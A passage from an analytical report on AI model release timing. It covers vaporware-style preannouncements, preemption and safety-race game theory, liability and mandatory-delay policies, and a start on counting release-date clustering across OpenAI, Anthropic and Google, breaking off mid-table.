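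Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, analyzed monthly sales of DVD players from April 1997 to June 2000, along with prices and the studios' commitments to release films on DVD. Sales dipped in the fall of 1997, and the data were generally consistent with the announcement of DIVX, a rival format, having slowed them. The effect did not last, and by mid-1999 manufacturers had shipped at least 1.9 million DVD players, compared with at most 165,000 for DIVX. Circuit City, which backed DIVX, then withdrew it, but this did not lead to a rise in DVD sales.

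This evidence is useful but not strong. It comes from one announcement, and the figures measure sales to shops, so some of the dip could reflect cautious retailers rather than hesitant viewers. Dranove and Gandal also could not tell whether Circuit City meant to mislead or was just too optimistic, though a rival selling DVD players that fall would have lost the same sales either way.

Rivals' reactions to a launch depend on how they interpret it. *Launch decisions and competitive reactions* (2002) found that established companies reacted more strongly when a launch seemed hostile or the company behind it seemed committed, and faster when they expected serious consequences for themselves. Research summarized by Wu and colleagues found that companies may also respond with marketing tools other than a new product.

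For AI developers, this suggests that a launch event or a price cut is as natural a reply to a rival's announcement as a new model, and it would be much easier to arrange within a few days. Counting only model releases would therefore miss some of the ways developers respond to each other.

### How film studios choose their dates

Film studios have to choose dates with rivals in mind, because every studio wants the same few weekends. Suppose two films could open on a holiday weekend, when ten million people will go to the cinema, or two weeks later. If both films open on the same weekend, they split the audience. What happens next depends on how many people would go on the later date and how strong the films are:

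- The films are equally strong and the later date would draw four million people. Both open on the holiday, because five million viewers are better than four million.
- The films are equally strong and the later date would draw six million. One film should move, but each studio would prefer that the other one did.
- The later date would draw four million, but one film would take seven million of the ten million holiday viewers. The weaker film moves, because four million viewers are better than three million.

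These cases correspond to the three kinds of equilibrium that Krider and Weinberg (1998) found in *Competitive Dynamics and the Introduction of New Products*. In their model, two films compete during a peak season of limited length. A studio that delays its film avoids its rival but gives up part of that season. Krider and Weinberg found support for the model in releases from the North American summer season of 1990.

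The second case gives a studio a reason to announce its date early. If it claims the holiday weekend first and seems unlikely to move, the other studio does better to choose another date, so the early announcement pushes releases apart. An early announcement by a studio with a weak film may fail, because a rival with a much stronger film can take the weekend anyway.

Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, used the release dates of American films to estimate a game in which distributors choose dates in turn, each with private information about its own situation. He estimated that films were too clustered around the big holiday weekends, and that box office revenue would rise if distributors moved some holiday releases by one or two weeks.

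Release dates can cluster excessively, and look like herding, even when studios aren't copying one another. In the first case above, the two films draw 10 million people in total on the holiday and could have drawn 14 million on separate dates, but neither studio wants to be the one that moves. Distributors might also overestimate the value of a holiday or underestimate the competition, each making the same mistake independently.

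AI developers have less reason either to cluster their releases or to spread them out. Demand for chatbots doesn't peak on holiday weekends, although developer conferences and companies' budget seasons may create small peaks. A model also doesn't lose most of its audience after two weeks, so reviewers and customers who are distracted on Thursday can still try it on Monday.

The biggest difference is that film studios usually publish exact dates months ahead, so they can see a clash coming, while AI developers tend to name only a month or a season, if anything. Two developers who would both prefer separate dates may still launch on the same day because neither knew the other's plan. A developer can also hold back a finished model until a rival launches, which is hard to do with a film that cinemas have already booked.

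### What AI developers promised and when they delivered

The table compares some prominent promises with what happened. Most of the promises come from company announcements or from posts by Altman and Musk on the social network X. Broken promises attract more attention than kept ones, so the table should not be used to estimate how often AI models are late.

| Model | Public promise | What happened | Theory that fits best |
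|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 | December 20, 2024: o3-mini around the end of January, o3 shortly after | o3-mini on January 31, 2025; o3 on April 16 | Mostly truthful preannouncement |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | February 12, 2025: within months; April 4: in a few months | Released August 7, 2025 | Truthful but vague preannouncement |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | March 31, 2025: in the coming months; June 10: later in the summer | Released August 5, 2025 | Delay without an obvious strategic motive |
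| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | April 5, 2025: previewed during training, with test scores | No general release | Overconfident promise |
| xAI's Grok 3.5 | April 29, 2025: to subscribers the next week | Never released; Grok 4 followed on July 9 | Overconfident promise |
| Anthropic's next Claude models | August 5, 2025: much larger improvements in the coming weeks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025 | Persuading customers to wait |
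| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | Still unreleased in September 2026 | Overconfident promise |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 5 | By the end of 2025; later, the first quarter of 2026; on November 10, 2026, better than Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | Both earlier deadlines passed without a release | Promise that customers should discount |

GPT-5 shows how a vague promise protects a developer's reputation. In February 2025 Altman said only that the model was months away. In April he changed the plan, saying OpenAI would release o3 separately and GPT-5 a few months later. He explained that GPT-5 would be better than expected, that combining its parts had proved difficult, and that OpenAI needed enough computing capacity. OpenAI released the model six months after the first promise, which was so vague that customers could hardly call it a lie or plan around it.

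Meta said in April 2025 that it had used the unfinished Behemoth model to help train the smaller Llama 4 models, which it released the same day. It also said that Behemoth beat leading rival models on several science and mathematics tests. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. This suggests a problem with what Wu and colleagues call ability, rather than a plan to deceive, though the difference did not help customers who had waited for Behemoth.

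In July 2025, Altman postponed the launch of OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. The launch had been planned for the following week, but he said the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. This delay is the opposite of what we would expect in a race. It also shows that a developer can announce a release date and still postpone it if it is not satisfied with its tests.

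Anthropic's promise of a better model in "the coming weeks" fits the theory of waiting customers most closely. Anthropic made it at the end of its announcement of Claude Opus 4.1, a modest upgrade, two days before GPT-5 came out. The promise gave Claude customers tempted by GPT-5 a reason to hold off. The improved model took nearly eight weeks, about the longest wait that "the coming weeks" can describe. But Anthropic might have said the same thing without a rival launch, so the timing alone cannot establish its motive.

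Musk's latest forecast for Grok 5 is a good test of the reputation model. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that he conceded the forthcoming Grok 4.8 would be worse than Claude Opus 5.5, then predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which puts the deadline between January 10 and February 10, 2027. In the model by Choi and colleagues, customers are more confident in the quality of a company's next product if it admits that one product is weak than if it lies. But Musk had already missed two deadlines for Grok 5, so a customer who must be 56% confident to wait, as in the example above, would need other evidence.

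Investors and staff may be a more important audience than customers for any of these statements. A developer that is behind has to keep all three, and investors and staff cannot switch as easily as a customer who pays $20 a month. A promise that does little to delay purchases could still help a company raise money or stop researchers from leaving.

### Choosing when to stay silent

Developers also decide when to say nothing. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) modeled the familiar pattern of long quiet periods, small updates and occasional major releases. The model has a single company whose technical position changes unpredictably. The company makes a cheap, easily reversed update (a "patch") when its position falls to one threshold, and a costly change that is harder to undo (a "pivot") when its position rises to another.

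The public learns about this position only through noisy signals, such as test results and safety reports, and the company controls how often they appear. Customers adopt the product once they are confident enough in it. Near a major decision, another noisy result could abruptly change public beliefs, so the company does best to stop publishing briefly and then act. It announces these quiet periods in advance so that customers do not treat the silence as bad news.

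Buhai derives several predictions that researchers could test with release notes and published evaluations. A company should publish fewer technical results just before a major release, and the results should vary less. Both should then jump on release. Performance should settle at different levels after patches and pivots. Buhai also predicts that debt will have little effect on the timing of patches, and that any effect will appear mainly in pivots.

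He did not test these predictions on data, and one assumption fits AI developers poorly. They seldom announce that they are about to go quiet, so outsiders have to guess whether silence means a big release, a failed training run or neither. Companies preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in 2026, also have legal reasons to be careful about what they promise.

The model has no rivals in it, so it shows that one company's own calculations can produce a lull followed by a burst of releases. Chamley and Gale's model produces a similar pattern because companies wait to learn from one another. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether a developer's silence ends when its own AI system is ready or when a rival releases one.

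## Releasing first or waiting for a rival to test the risk

A developer with no rivals could choose a release date by weighing a better model against earlier sales. With a rival, it also has to decide whether to release early to take the lead or wait to see if the rival's model causes harm. Economists have modeled both choices, which lead to different patterns of release dates.

### Why a race brings the first date forward

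*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two companies that can each choose when to adopt a new technology. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first to adopt earns extra profits until the other follows.

Suppose Alder plans to adopt on June 1, the best date for a company that is sure of being first. Birch can then do better by adopting on May 31. If Alder expects this, it will choose May 30, and so on. Adopting earlier costs more, so the process stops at the date when leading is no more profitable than following. One company adopts then, and the other waits until adoption is cheap enough to be worthwhile without a lead. Both earn the same, so the race has eliminated the extra profit from being first.

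*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) illustrates this with a technology that costs 20,000 at first and, if time is measured in years, about 21% less each year. A company that has adopted it earns 440 a year while it is the only adopter and 300 a year once a rival has adopted it too. With these numbers, a company sure of being first would adopt after 11.4 years and its rival after 13.0. The threat of preemption moves the first adoption forward to 10.1 years but doesn't change the second, so the two dates end up further apart.

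Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception when going first brings only a small gain. Both companies may then wait and adopt together at a late date. This can happen only if a company that has not yet adopted loses profits when its rival adopts. AI developers with older models on sale are in that position. Two of them could each hold back a new model, without any agreement, because each expects the other to respond quickly to a launch.

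### What a week of delay costs

In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of new frontier models. According to Evans (2026), it let Anthropic give its latest models only to about 100 named American companies and agencies, and OpenAI's new models faced the same restrictions. In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted, Dean Ball objected that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before better models appear, competition increases and margins shrink. He argued that every week of delay uses up some of that time. OpenAI had just hired Ball as head of strategic futures, as Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported, so his employer stood to gain from faster releases.

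Suppose a rival's better model will arrive on October 1. A developer that launches on July 1 can charge high prices for three months, and one that launches on August 1 can do so for two. But if a rule delayed every developer by a month, the July 1 launch would move to August 1 and the rival's to November 1, so the developer would still have three months of high prices. Ball's argument is therefore much stronger against a delay that affects one developer than against one that affects them all equally. Even an equal delay has costs, since the developer has already paid for training and must wait longer for revenue.

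The argument also doesn't require any reward for being first. A developer with a closing window should hurry even if it knows it will be second. Preemption additionally requires customers who would have chosen the rival if the rival had released first.

### An early release followed by a late one

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the theory to two AI developers. Both start work at time 0, and a model's quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−t), which rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 1. A developer's payoff is its model's quality times its market share, discounted at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. If a unit is three months, revenue loses about a tenth of its value with each quarter of delay.

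A developer with no rival should wait until quality growth slows to 10% per unit of time, which happens at *t* = 2.40, when quality is 0.91.

Now suppose there are two developers, and whoever releases first gets 60% of the market. Once one has released, the other has nobody left to race, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 40% of what a lone developer would, or 0.29. Leading is worth 0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), which reaches the same value at about *t* = 0.72. Each developer would rather follow before that time and lead after it.

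| Choice | Release date | Quality | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Lead | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Follow | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Release at the same moment as the rival | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

In Qi's model, one developer releases at 0.72 and the other at 2.40, about five months apart if a unit is three months. Qi claims that both release at 0.72, but the last row of the table shows why this is wrong. If they release together, each gets half the market and a payoff of 0.24, so either could do better by waiting until 2.40. Releasing a moment before the rival would also yield 0.29. An earlier lemma in Qi's paper rules out this kind of simultaneous release.

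The mistake matters because Qi treats clustered releases as evidence for the model. The paper's main example is November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released models between the 12th and the 24th. Preemption between two developers can explain an early release, but not this cluster. The mistake also exaggerates the harm. Qi's measure of social welfare sets harm equal to the square of a model's shortfall from perfect quality. By that measure, the race does roughly half as much damage when only one developer rushes.

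Ball's argument corresponds to a higher discount rate in this model. At a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a developer with no rival would release at time 1.10 with quality 0.67. An early release is weak evidence of a race, because an impatient developer would release early even without a rival.

The 60% share is the model's most doubtful assumption, because it means the leader keeps most of the market with an AI system of quality 0.51 even after a rival offers one of 0.91. This could happen if most customers were locked in, but many AI customers can switch easily. If the leader kept only half the market, there would be no race and both developers would release at 2.40.

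### Races with three or more developers

Adding a third company can lead two of them to adopt at the same time. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's version, an adopter earns 440 a year while it is the only one, 300 when two companies have adopted and 150 when all three have. Being third is much worse than being second, so companies race for second place, which brings the second adoption forward to 11.0 years. To have the market to itself, a company would have to adopt even earlier, and the extra cost would exceed the gain from a short period of slightly higher profits. The first two companies therefore adopt together at 11.0 years, and the third follows at 15.9.

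If an adopter with one rival earned 240 instead of 300, being the only adopter would be worth more and adopting second would be worth less. The three companies would then adopt separately, after 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9 years. The cluster depends on adopting first and adopting second being almost equally attractive. It can form even if companies don't copy each other, learn nothing useful from a rival's move and gain nothing from adopting alongside others.

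Three or four frontier developers might fit this description. For example, if big customers usually sign up with two suppliers, first and second place could be almost equally valuable and third place much less so. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that earlier researchers often took faster adoption after a rival's move as evidence of learning or of shared benefits, when preemption alone could produce it.

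Qi also extends the AI model to more developers and concludes that competition makes releases earlier and less safe. With four developers, the leader still gets 60% of the market and the other three share 40%. Following is now worth so little that the first release comes at time 0.18, when quality is only 0.16. The other three are identical, so they have the same best release date and all release at time 2.40, without racing each other.

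This conclusion depends on how new rivals change market shares. Suppose the leader always wins one and a half times as many customers as each follower. The leader's share is still 60% against one rival, but only 33% against three. The first release would then come at 0.72 with any number of developers. In this model, the conflict Qi describes between antitrust policy and safety arises only if new competitors shrink each follower's share by a larger proportion than the leader's.

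### A race with models that may be unsafe

In Qi's model, developers know exactly how good and how safe their models are. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study developers that do not know whether their models are safe. (Choi also worked on the model of vaporware with two successive products.) Their model has two developers and two periods, and works as follows:

- Each developer's model is either safe or unsafe. A safe model earns a profit in every period in which it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in its first period, and its developer pays for part of the harm.
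- A developer that releases in the first period finds out whether its model is safe. If it isn't, the developer withdraws it and it does no further harm.
- A developer that waits can run a beta test, a trial before general release. The test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a danger.
- The two models' risks may be correlated, for example because both developers used similar methods. Each developer can see what happened to a rival's released model, but not the rival's private test results.
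- If both developers release in the same period, they split the market and any losses equally. If one releases a safe model first and the other follows, the leader keeps more than half of the market in the second period.

Suppose a safe model earns $100 million per period on its own and an unsafe one costs its developer $100 million. Each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the two are always safe or unsafe together, and the beta test is perfect. Releasing in the first period then loses $10 million on average in that period, while waiting reveals the danger for free. The developers would earn the most in total if both waited. Whether they do so depends on how much of the market the leader would keep:

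| Each developer's average profit over both periods | Leader keeps 60% | Leader keeps 70% | Leader keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release early | $17.5 million | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Both wait | $22.5 million | $22.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Release early while the rival waits | $17.0 million | $21.5 million | $26.0 million |
| Wait while the rival releases early | $18.0 million | $13.5 million | $9.0 million |
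| Outcome | Both wait | Both wait or both release early | Both release early |

If the leader keeps 80%, each developer does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both do, and each ends up with $17.5 million instead of $22.5 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

At 70%, Alder's better choice depends on what Birch does. If Birch waits, Alder makes $22.5 million by waiting and $21.5 million by releasing, so it should wait. If Birch releases, Alder makes $17.5 million by releasing and $13.5 million by waiting, so it should release. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release, a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Releases can cluster in this way even though neither developer is copying the other's judgment, because releasing becomes more attractive when the rival releases (strategic complementarity).

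In this case, Alder should release early if it thinks Birch is more than 20% likely to do so. A rumor could therefore lead both developers to release early even though neither wanted that outcome. A believable promise to wait could prevent this.

The fear of missing out depends on assuming that developers split their losses. A developer that releases alone bears the whole expected loss of $10 million in the first period, but one that releases alongside a rival bears only half. Splitting losses makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less sense if a single user could cause a catastrophe with either model. If each developer had to pay the full $100 million for an unsafe model, each would lose $10 million over the two periods by releasing together. Both would then wait if the leader's share were 70%, but at 80% one would release early and the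 other would follow.

A 55% chance of disaster is much higher than developers would accept, but the same logic applies to smaller risks with bigger losses. Suppose each model has a 1.1% chance of being unsafe, which would cost its developer $9.9 billion. The average loss from releasing alone in the first period is still $10 million. But because both models are almost certain to be safe, the developers will almost certainly compete in the second period, which makes the lead worth more. For both to release early, the leader needs to keep just over 60% of the market, compared with 72% in the original example. A rare catastrophe can therefore give developers more reason to race than a common one with the same average loss.

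Choi and colleagues give several reasons why a leader might keep its customers. Users' questions and corrections help it improve the model, and a personal assistant that knows someone's habits is hard to replace. They also argue that a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. That advantage doesn't require a public release, so it is a reason to finish a model first, not to release it first.

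### Waiting for a rival to run the experiment

The opposite problem appears when tests miss many dangers. Suppose the two models are still either both safe or both unsafe, but the chance that they are unsafe is 61%, the beta test catches only three-quarters of unsafe models, and the leader keeps 60% of the market. A model that passes the test still has a 28% chance of being unsafe. A public release by either developer reveals for certain whether both models are safe.

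The average profits are now:

- If both release early, each earns $8.5 million.
- If both wait, each earns $6.2 million.
- If only one releases early, it earns $1.4 million and the other earns $15.6 million.

Alder would most like Birch to release first. Alder could then enter if Birch's release showed the market to be safe, or stay out and avoid the loss if it didn't. Birch would likewise prefer Alder to go first, so both wait and earn $6.2 million each, although each would earn more if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

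A developer that waits in this way is free-riding, and its behavior can look like herding. Suppose Birch releases a model, nothing goes wrong and Alder releases a similar one two months later. If Alder is free-riding, it follows because it has seen the results, whereas in an information cascade it would follow because it assumed that Birch had good reasons for its decision. If Birch's model had caused serious harm soon after release, a free-riding Alder would have canceled its own release, but an Alder that had treated Birch's decision as proof of safety would already have released its model.

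Real developers can learn less from a rival than this theoretical model assumes. In the model, an unsafe AI system always causes harm that everyone can see in the first period. If a real system would help with a biological attack once in five years, two months without an incident are very little evidence that it is safe. The developer must also be able to withdraw the system, which is impossible once anyone can download it.

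Waiting isn't necessarily bad for society. The developers in the example lose profits by waiting, but most of the harm from a catastrophe may fall on other people. Choi and colleagues show that if this harm is large enough, and the second period doesn't matter much more than the first, society is better off if neither developer releases early. Free-riding then prevents a dangerous release, and it is a problem only when the possible harm is small enough that learning from a release is worth the risk.

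### How correlation and testing change the outcome

Correlation between the models' risks can strengthen both the race and the free-riding. In the example with the perfect test, a lead is valuable only if both models are safe. If Birch's model is unsafe, Birch drops out and Alder has the market to itself anyway. Suppose the leader keeps 80% of the market. If the models' risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 20%, and waiting is stable for both developers. If the risks are perfectly correlated, the chance is 45%, and both release early, whatever each expects the other to do. The switch comes at a correlation of about 0.53.

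Correlation also determines how much a developer learns from its rival. Suppose again that each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe and that a test catches three-quarters of unsafe models. Alder waits, and its test finds nothing wrong:

| What Alder knows | Chance its model is unsafe if correlation is 0.5 | Chance its model is unsafe if correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own clean test | 23% | 23% |
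| Its own clean test, and Birch's model was safe | 9% | 3% |
| Its own clean test, and Birch's model was unsafe | 46% | 72% |

If the gain from a safe release equals the loss from a dangerous one, Alder should release when the chance of danger is below 50%. At a correlation of 0.5, Alder would release regardless of what happened to Birch, so it has little to gain by waiting for Birch's results. At 0.8, it wouldn't release if Birch's model was unsafe, so it has a reason to let Birch go first. Even without any correlation, a developer may wait in the hope that its rival will release, fail and leave the market.

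Better tests do not always lead to better release decisions. In the free-riding example, if a test catches 62% of unsafe models, one developer releases early and the other waits. This is as good for their total profits as releasing together, because one release is enough to test the risk. At 75%, both wait, although at least one should release. Above 80%, both are right to wait, because they learn nearly as much from the test as they would from a release.

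Better tests can also create a race to the bottom, at least by Choi and colleagues' definition. In the example where the leader gets an 80% share, both developers would prefer to release early if tests caught fewer than 90% of unsafe models, so competition would change nothing. With better tests, both would gain by waiting and testing, but they still release early because neither wants to let the other lead. They release no earlier than they would with worse tests, but competition now stops them from waiting when both would benefit.

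Choi and colleagues also compare different levels of risk, treating both periods as equally important and setting the loss from an unsafe model equal to the profit from a safe one. When the chance of danger is a little over 50%, the main problem is a race to the bottom. As the chance rises, insufficient entry becomes the main problem, and above 73% nobody releases early, with or without competition. Below 67%, a bigger advantage for the leader can replace insufficient entry with a race to the bottom.

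### Minimum standards and liability

Qi favors a minimum quality standard. If regulators require a quality of 0.93, both developers release at *t* = 2.64, the earliest date they can meet the standard and the best date for society in Qi's example. Even a standard of about 0.63 would make them release together, because half the market at that quality is worth more to each developer than 40% of it later. A common legal threshold can make releases both safer and more simultaneous, so a cluster of releases does not by itself show recklessness.

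This result assumes that better models are safer. That may be true of accuracy, but a model that is better at programming is also better at writing malicious software. A useful standard would have to measure danger and safeguards separately from capability. Regulators must also be able to define it, and Qi notes that the European bodies responsible for the EU AI Act's technical standards have repeatedly fallen behind schedule. If a standard covers only one country, developers can release elsewhere first.

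Making developers pay for harm reduces the incentive to release early but does not remove it. Qi considers a tax equal to the harm that a model of a given quality would cause, with each developer paying in proportion to its market share. In the example where the leader has a 60% share, the tax moves the first release from 0.72 to 1.05, still far short of 2.64. The tax makes a poor model less profitable, but the leader still gets more customers than the follower.

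Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about liability. Under their formula, a developer should pay less than the full harm because it doesn't receive the full benefit. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit from a safe model, the developer should pay a quarter of the harm from an unsafe one. This gives the right incentive to a developer without rivals or to two developers that decide together, but it doesn't stop two developers from racing when they decide separately.

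Higher liability could also stop the race. In the example with an 80% share for the leader, both developers would wait if an unsafe model cost them $131 million instead of $100 million. But a penalty that high would make a developer with no rivals too cautious. The penalty also works only if the developer can pay it, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any company before it paid in full.

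Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce the advantage of going first, for example by supporting open-weight models, which give customers a cheap alternative and make it harder for a leader to lock them in. Qi is less sure about this remedy, because a leader that expects a free competitor may release sooner to earn what it can before the competitor arrives. Both arguments can hold if open-weight models weaken the race once available but speed it up just beforehand.

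### Would a mandatory delay backfire?

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse. Suppose developers must announce that a model is finished, then wait 0.36 units of time before releasing it, and may not improve it in the meantime. According to Qi, a developer that would have released at 0.72 will now announce at 0.36 so that it can still release at 0.72. The model's quality would then be 0.30 instead of 0.51.

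The calculation does not support this. The delay postpones both the leader's and the follower's revenue by 0.36, so both payoffs shrink by the same proportion, and leading and following are still equally good at 0.72. The first developer announces at 0.72 and releases at 1.08, with the same quality of 0.51. In the appendix, Qi correctly cancels the effect of the delay from both sides of the comparison but then draws the wrong conclusion. If quality is frozen during the wait, customers get the same model later, which is a much smaller loss than the one Qi describes.

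A delay could still backfire if something else fixed the release date. For example, a developer might have promised a big customer a new model by September 1. If the law required a two-month wait, the developer would have to stop work on the model by July 1. The size of this problem depends on how many release dates are fixed this way.

Qi acknowledges that a delay could help if developers could keep improving their models during the wait, or if the review caught bad models. Both seem realistic for AI. A developer could fix a flaw that reviewers found and resubmit the model, and it could keep working on its next model during the review. Qi compares the review to drug approval, in which a company cannot change the formula midway. But drug regulators also reject some drugs, which Qi's model leaves out.

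In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, developers use the waiting time for testing. In the example where the leader gets an 80% share, a compulsory delay would end the race and raise each developer's profit from $17.5 million to $22.5 million, so both should welcome it. The same delay would be expensive if tests were poor and developers could learn much more from a release at an acceptable risk.

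| Remedy | Effect in the models | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Ends Qi's race and makes both developers release together | Regulators can measure safety, and the rule covers all rivals |
| Mandatory delay with no testing or improvements | Postpones the same models | Nothing else fixes the release date |
| Mandatory delay with good testing | Ends Choi and colleagues' race | Tests catch most dangers |
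| Liability or a tax on harm | Makes early release less attractive, but may not end the race | Developers can afford to pay |
| A smaller advantage for the leader | Weakens the race | Developers do not rush to release before the change |

According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's proposed pause before a new model helps build its successor, but thinks the pause should begin only when the developer releases the model to the public. He argues that a public release is less dangerous than letting a model help build a more powerful one, so a developer that isn't confident enough to release a model should not use it to build its successor.

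Patel's version would let outsiders find problems before the model helped to build its successor. It would also give developers another reason to release early, because a developer that released a week sooner could use the model for its own research a week sooner. In Qi's terms, this raises the cost of delay even for a developer with no rivals. A safety requirement for release would reduce this problem, because a developer could not gain earlier research use by releasing a model that had failed its tests.

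## Are release dates closer together than chance would make them?

The release dates of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from January 2025 to July 2026 show little sign of clustering, although races, free-riding and shared legal standards can all bring dates together in theory. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day twice, slightly more often than chance would predict. But releases by the three companies fell within a week of each other about as often as they would if the companies ignored one another. There are too few releases to rule out a moderate effect, and even clear clustering would not prove that one company had influenced another.

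### Why similar timing does not show influence

In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), the economist Charles Manski compares this problem to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both. Manski points out that the observer would have to learn some optics, because more observations would not help.

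Members of a group may act alike because they respond to what the others do, to what the others are like, or to circumstances they all share. Anthropic might release a model because OpenAI has just released one, because OpenAI has a large sales force, or because both companies have received new chips. Manski calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, and his best-known analysis of it is *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993).

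In a simple version of his model, each developer's extra releases equal β times the average for all developers, plus γ times the number of chip deliveries. Suppose every developer makes two extra releases after each delivery. If β is 0 and γ is 2, the chips account for both releases. If β is 1/2 and γ is 1, the chips lead to one extra release and the rivals' average of two leads to the other. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, no matter how many deliveries we observe. But if developers stopped reacting to each other, the number of extra releases would stay the same in the first case and halve in the second.

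A delivery that reached only Alder would be more informative, because if Birch then released more models too, it would probably be responding to Alder. Events that affect only one frontier developer are rare, because these developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and face many of the same laws.

In the working paper that preceded the 1993 article, Manski (1991) warned that looking at who moved first solves the problem only if researchers know how long influence takes, and that they rarely have evidence on this. Three days is too short for a company to build a competing model in response to a rival's release, but it could be long enough to launch a finished one. A shared cause may also affect one company a few days before the other.

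Manski concluded that behavioral data alone are too weak to support strong claims, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons.

### More releases mean more coincidences

Developers now release models so often that near-simultaneous launches would be common even if developers did not influence each other's timing. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Segreto's *The Release Clock* also found that the gaps between flagship models from seven developers were shrinking rapidly.

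The number of coincidences grows faster than the number of releases. If the two companies release equally often, a combined rate of one model every 73 days means 2.5 releases each per year, and one every 18 days means about ten each. The number of pairs expected by chance to fall within three days rises from about one every eight years to nearly two a year. Someone who followed the industry throughout would notice many more close launches and might wrongly conclude that the companies had begun to watch each other.

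A changing release rate can also mislead a statistical test. Suppose two developers each release four models in one year and 16 in the next. If a researcher assumes a constant rate, the expected number of pairs, with one release from each developer, that fall within three days of each other by chance is 3.8. Calculating each year separately gives 5.2, because both developers made most of their releases in the second year.

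### How a study of television dealt with the problem

Television networks often introduce similar new shows at about the same time. They may be copying one another, or they may all have noticed the same change in viewers' tastes. Kennedy (2002), in *Strategy Fads and Competitive Convergence*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at how well the shows did.

Kennedy found that networks imitated each other, and that on average the imitative shows performed worse than the distinctive ones. This is hard to explain by a change in taste, since shows that gave viewers what they had begun to want should have done well. Kennedy also found the results consistent with herding but hard to reconcile with standard models of competition, in which companies choose how similar to make their products.

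Soda, Zaheer and Carlone (2008), in *Imitative behavior*, likewise found that imitation lowered performance among 501 Italian television productions over 12 years.

A similar study of AI would compare launches close to a rival's with launches in weeks when no rival released a model. Developers do not usually publish revenue for each model, but researchers could use downloads or traffic through services that sell access to many models. Poor results for launches close to a rival's would still be ambiguous, because a race could also lead a developer to release an unfinished model. Kennedy studied what networks chose to show, which is closer to a developer's choice of training method than to its choice of release date.

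### Choosing the dates to count

No published study appears to have tested whether AI release dates cluster. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest. It measures how many months typically pass between a developer's successive advances on a benchmark, using eight developers and 24 benchmarks, but does not test whether different developers' advances coincide. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists 338 releases from January 2025 to October 2026, but only by month. Economists have compiled release calendars to study how stock or bond markets respond to new models, as in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), rather than how developers respond to each other.

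The research group Epoch AI publishes a dated list of models and an index that combines their scores on many benchmarks. It has not counted how often releases fall close together, so the counts below are this report's own, based on Epoch's list. They cover the 577 days from January 1, 2025, to July 31, 2026.

| Developer | Release days in 2025 | Release days in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jan 31, Feb 27, Apr 14, Apr 16, Jun 10, Aug 5, Aug 7, Oct 7, Nov 13, Dec 11 | Feb 5, Mar 5, Mar 17, Apr 23, May 5, Jul 9 | 16 |
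| Anthropic | Feb 24, May 22, Aug 5, Sep 29, Oct 15, Nov 24 | Feb 5, Feb 17, Apr 16, May 28, Jun 9, Jun 30, Jul 24 | 13 |
| Google (Gemini) | Jan 21, Feb 5, Mar 31, Apr 17, May 6, May 20, Jun 5, Jun 17, Sep 25, Nov 18, Dec 17 | Feb 19, Mar 3, May 19, Jul 21 | 15 |

The table counts release days rather than models. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, but this was one timing decision, so counting it three times would exaggerate any clustering. The Google row leaves out Gemma, Google's family of smaller open-weight models.

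The release rate was steady over this period, with 22 of the 44 release days in each half, so a rising rate should not distort the results much.

### Counting coincidences

Suppose two developers have n₁ and n₂ release days, spread independently and evenly over T days. There are n₁ × n₂ pairs. A pair falls within w days of each other if the second release lands on any of 2w + 1 days, counting the day of the first release and the w days on either side of it. The expected number of close pairs is therefore n₁ × n₂ × (2w + 1) / T. For same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic, this is 16 × 13 × 1 / 577, or 0.36.

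| Companies | Same day: actual (expected) | Within 3 days: actual (expected) | Within 7 days: actual (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
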